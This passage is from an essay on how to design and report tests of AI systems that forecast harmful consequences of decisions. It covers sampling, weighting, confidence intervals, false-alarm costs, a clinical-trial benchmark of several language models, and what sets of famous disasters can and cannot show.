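A regulator who sees all 1,000 drugs would learn something from the system's flags, even though the system looks useless in the matched set, where it flags harmful and harmless drugs equally often. The weights in the last column are 4 for a harmless drug of the risky class (80 ÷ 20) and 89 for any other harmless drug (890 ÷ 10). She can calculate these weights only if she knows how many drugs of each kind are in the register.

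Without weights, a matched set can't be used to estimate the base rate, the positive predictive value in use, or how much class and year help to predict harm. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* warns that matching introduces bias into estimates of how well a medical marker predicts disease, and *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* states that adjusting for the matched factors is essential. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues found that unweighted results were further off when they matched on a factor related to the model's predictions, and that weighting corrected this.

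A researcher with enough cases could use both a random sample, to estimate how well the system would perform in use, and matched pairs, to test whether it can tell similar decisions apart.

### How many harmless cases?

The standard error shows roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value because of chance. For specificity c measured on n harmless cases it is:

standard error = √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

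At a specificity of 90%, the standard error of the specificity estimate is 0.067 with 20 harmless cases and 0.015 with 400. Halving the standard error requires four times as many harmless cases.

If a system gets 18 of 20 harmless cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 68% to 99%. If 5% of decisions are harmful and the system catches 80% of them, between 12% and 78% of its warnings could be correct. If it gets 360 of 400 harmless cases right, the interval narrows to 87% to 93%, and with the same assumptions, between 24% and 37% of its warnings would be correct.

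The precision of the sensitivity estimate likewise depends on the number of harmful cases. If sensitivity is 80%, the standard error is 0.073 with 30 harmful cases, the number expected in a random sample of 600 decisions, and 0.028 with 200 harmful cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, unlike the 40 questions about five rule changes on Weibo.

### Hidden harms counted as false alarms

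Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are harmful, but the search finds only 60 of them. A system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 harmful decisions and 90 harmless ones, so 47% of its warnings are correct. If it flags the recorded and unrecorded harmful decisions at the same rate, only 48 of its 170 warnings will match a recorded harm. Its measured positive predictive value is then 28%, and its measured specificity falls slightly, to 87%.

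Searching harder for harms only where the system raised a false alarm can only raise its score. Each new harm found turns one of the system's errors into a success, while the harms it missed stay hidden. Biesheuvel and colleagues make the equivalent point about medicine, where every patient in a study should ideally have the definitive test, whatever the earlier results were.

A fairer second search covers random samples of both the cases the system flagged and the cases it didn't, mixed together so that the person searching can't tell which is which. The researcher can then estimate from the results how many harms the first search missed in each group.

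### A working example with 7,207 trials

Koyun built a large case set from ClinicalTrials.gov (*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, 2026). The cases are about whether treatments worked, not whether they had side effects, but the same sampling and checks would suit a test of harm.

Koyun started with all 30,119 completed mid-stage and late-stage trials that had posted results, and kept those whose main result was a single number for each group of at least 20 people. Koyun then removed groups that could not be fairly compared, which left 9,996 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group, from 7,207 trials. Most exclusions depended on data format or trial design, and none depended on fame.

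The systems had to predict the difference between the two groups. Koyun's main test used 878 comparisons in which the outcome was the share of patients with a certain result, such as recovery. As a control, Koyun also hid the treatment. The system still saw the illness, the type of patient, the outcome measured and whether the comparison group got a placebo, but not the drug. The gain from knowing the treatment is:

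interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with treatment shown ÷ squared error with treatment hidden)

A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment did not help. The table also shows how much of the squared error each system removed, compared with always predicting the average effect in the earlier trials.

| System | Error removed, treatment shown | Error removed, treatment hidden | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
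|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 21% | 30% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The statistical model did worse with information about the treatment than without it, and Sonnet 5 kept most of its accuracy without that information. Much of the apparent skill came from patterns in how trials of a certain kind usually turn out. Without the control, all four systems would have seemed able to predict what treatments do.

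Sonnet 5 did make some use of the treatment. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, its prediction changed direction in 86% of cases. When Koyun substituted an unrelated drug, such as the hay fever medicine loratadine, its predictions were worse than with no drug named.

With the treatment's name hidden, Haiku 4.5 still guessed the class of drug correctly from the rest of the description 45% of the time, against 2% by chance, and the exact drug 21% of the time. Interventional skill therefore understates how much the treatment contributes to a prediction.

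Koyun also checked the answer key. In a random sample of 100 comparisons from the first version, every number matched the registry, but a language model flagged 24 comparisons as invalid. Koyun reviewed these and agreed that 19 were invalid. Some compared two doses of the same drug. Under stricter rules, 96 of a new sample of 100 passed. Koyun reviewed only the flagged comparisons, so errors that the model missed may remain.

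The first version had also included group descriptions posted with the results. Nearly 14% of the descriptions contained words such as "responded" or "remission", which can reveal the outcome. With the descriptions included, Sonnet 5's interventional skill on the corrected comparisons was 0.27 instead of 0.20, although the difference could be due to chance. It had been 0.39 before the corrections, so errors in a case set can make a system look much better than it is.

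A researcher could use the same control in a test of harm by giving the system the illness, the patients, the company and the year, but not the drug. If the system predicts serious side effects as well without the drug as with it, it has probably learned which kinds of drug tend to get warnings. That knowledge would help a regulator decide where to look first, but not which of two drugs for the same illness is safer.

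### What a test report should state

STARD is a medical checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, researchers following it should publish a table of test results against true diagnoses, but many of the AI studies in that review did not report enough to reconstruct one. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes a version for AI that also covers where the data came from and how people labelled them.

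A report on a foresight test should state at least:

- the selection rule, including the frame, the dates, the method of drawing cases, the weights and how many cases dropped out at each step
- the severity threshold, the follow-up period, the search for harm and the number of cases with each label
- the harm share of the case set and the estimated base rate in the frame
- sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the four counts behind them
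- calibration, weighted if the researcher oversampled harmful cases
- the score of a program that always gives the same answer

The last item can change how a result looks. In one of Dooskin's tests, a panel of repeated runs of the same model was unanimous on 33 website experiments and right on 76% of them, but always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time.

The report should also give results at several base rates, because readers will have different uses in mind. For the system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the results per 1,000 decisions would be:

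| Base rate | Warnings | Correct warnings | Harmful decisions missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 2 | 7% |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 40 | 67% |

The row closest to the sampling frame's base rate is the most trustworthy. The other rows assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when harm is rarer or more common, which is often untrue of medical tests.

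## What can a set made only of famous cases still show?

A set of famous disasters can't show how often a system raises false alarms. Someone could still defend the set because it tests whether a system can name a harm. They could also argue that missing a disaster may do far more harm than a false alarm, that scholars often learn from cases that all had the same outcome, and that some supposed false alarms later prove right. These arguments justify some uses of the set, though fewer than a high score might suggest.

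### Naming a known harm

A researcher can use disasters alone to test whether a system can name side effects, by telling it that each decision had a serious one and asking what it was. Officials need this skill once they have decided to investigate a proposal.

The researcher has to allow for vague answers, because "people will find a way round the rule" fits many disasters. She could let the system name three harms for each decision and score each list twice. The first score would compare the list with that decision's documented harm, and the second with the harm from another decision in the same field. Suppose the lists for 40 disasters match their own case 28 times and the wrong case 10 times. Then perhaps ten of the 28 matches came from answers vague enough to fit almost any case.

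Even with this control, the system may remember the case, so a correct answer is still weak evidence of foresight. A wrong answer is more informative, because the system failed even though its training text probably described the harm.

A wrong answer doesn't prove poor foresight either. The model may have misread the question, or the answer key may be wrong, as it could be for the Delhi cobras. Frances Kelsey's question about thalidomide in pregnancy might earn no marks under a narrow key, because she did not predict missing limbs.

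### The cost of missing a disaster

Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that which error to minimise depends largely on whether the science affects people's welfare. She thinks it seems more appropriate in pure science to avoid false claims of harm. A drug regulator may reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one disaster like thalidomide.

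How many depends on the costs. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed harm cost L, and assume that a correct warning prevents the harm at no cost. At a base rate of 5%, 2,000 decisions include 100 harmful ones. System A, which warns readily, misses five of these and raises 1,140 false alarms. The more cautious System B misses 25 and raises 190. Their costs are:

cost of A = 1,140 + 5L

cost of B = 190 + 25L

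A prevents 20 more harms but raises 950 more false alarms, so its total loss is lower only if L exceeds 950 ÷ 20, or 47.5. The comparison should also include two programs that need no foresight, one that never warns and has a total loss of 100L, and one that warns about every decision and has a total loss of 1,900.

| Cost of a missed harm, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Never warn |
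| 2.5 to 47.5 | System B |
| 47.5 to 152 | System A |
| Above 152 | Warn about every decision |

If missing a disaster is so bad that false alarms don't matter by comparison, the best policy is to treat every decision as dangerous, which doesn't require a forecasting system.

The break-even point between A and B also depends on the base rate p:

break-even L = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (B's specificity − A's specificity) ÷ (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity)

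It rises to 247.5 at a base rate of 1% and falls to 10 at a base rate of 20%.

A test made only of disasters measures only the two systems' sensitivities. If A raises no more false alarms than B, A is better whatever L is. At the other extreme, where A flags every harmless decision and B flags none, the break-even value of L at a 5% base rate is 95. So the researcher can tell that A is better than B only if a missed harm is worse than 95 false alarms. Even then, without A's specificity, she may not know whether A is better than the program that always warns.

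The break-even point also depends on the assumption that correct warnings prevent harm. If officials prevent only a quarter of the harms they hear about in time, each prevented harm has to save four times as much to justify A's extra false alarms, and the break-even point rises from 47.5 to 190.

False alarms can also do harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner describe the American response to an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in January 1976. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The expected epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among them as among other people.

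The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion, or about 31 and 17 times as much. These ratios are crude, since the figures come from different years and vaccination would not have prevented every case. But if L equalled either ratio, B would be cheaper than A. Officials in 1976 feared something much worse, a repeat of the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people worldwide.

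Each false alarm may also have worse consequences as they accumulate. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who studied old health warnings to see which had proved true, points out that acting on a false one damages regulators' credibility and makes it harder to deal with the next risk. With A, 92% of warnings would be false, and officials might stop reading them. However, a warning need not lead straight to a national programme. In 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. A limited first response like this makes the consequences of a false alarm less serious and so strengthens the case for a system like A, provided the delay doesn't let the predicted harm happen. Other officials thought that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

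### What scholars learn from a single outcome

Gary King, who co-developed the rare-events correction, argued with two other political scientists in 1994 that researchers can learn nothing about an outcome's causes from cases that all share that outcome, and advised against such studies. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought this went too far and defended three uses of such studies.

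- **Eliminating explanations.** If a supposed cause is absent from one of the cases, the outcome can occur without it. For example, Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat in war, which is enough to refute the claim that revolutions require one. Nobody has to examine peaceful countries to see this.
- **Finding new explanations.** When little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two cases can give researchers new ideas and help them decide what to measure in a larger study.
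- **Reasoning about what might have happened.** Researchers can ask how a case would have gone if one thing had been different, such as whether tests in pregnant animals would have kept thalidomide off the market. The answer depends on argument, since the alternative never happened.

A forecaster needs to know both what disasters have in common and how many harmless decisions share those features. A set made only of famous cases leaves out the harmless decisions, so prediction is not among the three things it can still show.

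All three uses have equivalents in AI testing. One missed disaster refutes the claim that a system catches every serious harm. Reading the system's wrong answers may suggest why it fails, for instance because it overlooks how people adapt to a new rule. A researcher can then change one fact in the description of a decision and see whether the answer changes, although this tests the system's reasoning, not its accuracy.

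Collier and Mahoney themselves raise the main objection, which is that researchers who find a complicated explanation for extreme cases may wrongly apply it to all cases. Their example is a study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke of American attempts to deter attacks, in which nearly all the cases were failures. Collier and Mahoney admired the study's explanation of why deterrence fails in different ways. But they objected to its use of these failures to judge the general theory of deterrence, because a theory that is right about most crises could still look bad in a collection of failures.

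A set made only of disasters can show whether a system identifies medical injuries more often than harms caused by people exploiting a rule, but not whether the system is right about how decisions generally turn out.

Even if only disasters matter, leaving out other cases can make it harder to find what causes them. Collier and Mahoney illustrate the problem with invented data, in which a one-point rise in a cause goes with a rise of 0.77 points in the outcome across all cases, but only 0.18 points among cases with a high outcome. Cases with a high outcome tend to have other factors raising it, which obscures the cause under study. A researcher who looked only at disasters could therefore underrate a common cause of disasters.

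Adding other cases may not solve the problem, because researchers can disagree about which cases are comparable. Collier and Mahoney questioned one of Geddes's comparisons, in which labour repression and growth were almost unrelated among the more advanced developing countries. They thought the relationship would become clearly positive if she added Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines and reinterpreted the records of Chile, Argentina and Uruguay. They still recommend including comparison cases, but their objection is a reason to choose those cases carefully.

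### Alarms that proved right

If most alleged false alarms turned out to be real dangers, a test that ignored false alarms would lose less. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They looked for regulatory false positives, cases where a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

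They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most of them from a few publications. They then checked each case against current scientific reviews and accepted only four as false positives. The counts in the table follow the classification in Hansen and Tickner's later chapter.

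| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the swine flu programme, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

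The very low rate of false positives, four out of 88, depends on a narrow definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link, but it isn't one of the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 undecided cases could change the rate even more. If governments had acted on all of them and none of the risks proved real, there would be 36 false positives.

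Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected to the "real" category. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had counted risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. That could explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that the literature contains few genuine false positives.

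Even if the researchers had classified every case correctly, their list could not show how often warnings are false alarms, because they compiled it from published complaints about overreaction. It would omit warnings that everyone accepts as correct and false alarms that everyone soon forgot. The 4.5% is the share of those complaints that the researchers upheld. It doesn't support their conclusion that false positives are rare compared with missed harms, because that comparison would require comparable counts of both.

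Mazur got a very different result when he used Edward Lawless's list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were not. These cases were also famous, so 42% isn't a general rate of false alarms either. The two studies even disagree about individual cases. The review treats the alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner call it undecided.

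Lawless's list included both true and false warnings, so Mazur could compare them. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than warnings from a government agent or a campaign group. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. Mazur could not have learned either fact from a list of true warnings alone.

People had raised these warnings in public, often with some evidence. We can learn little from them about the 60% of harmless decisions that System A flags.

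### Claims the set can support

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what researchers can infer from machine-learning tests, explains that broader conclusions depend on more assumptions, each needing its own evidence. To claim that a system failed to name the documented harm in 12 of 40 cases, for example, researchers need little more than a fair question, a reliable record and a consistent marking rule. To claim that the system predicts consequences well, they also need evidence that it didn't remember the outcomes, can recognise harmless decisions, and does as well on ordinary cases as on famous ones.

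| Claim about a system | Can a set of famous disasters support it? |
|---|---|
| It failed to name a documented harm | Yes, if the record of the harm is sound |
| It named 28 of 40 documented harms | Yes, but some answers may be remembered or vague |
| It named more of these harms than another system did | Yes, if both had the same questions and answer limits |
| It does not catch every serious harm | Yes, if it predicted no harm in even one well-documented case |
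| It worked out the harms without remembering them | No, this needs outcomes that its training text did not contain |
| It can tell harmful decisions from harmless ones | No, this needs harmless cases |
| Its warnings are usually correct | No, this needs specificity and a base rate |
| It predicts consequences well | No, this needs ordinary decisions as well as a check for memory |

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a sound claim about ability may not carry over to practice. An official with fifty proposals still has to find out which ones to worry about before the ability to name harms is useful.
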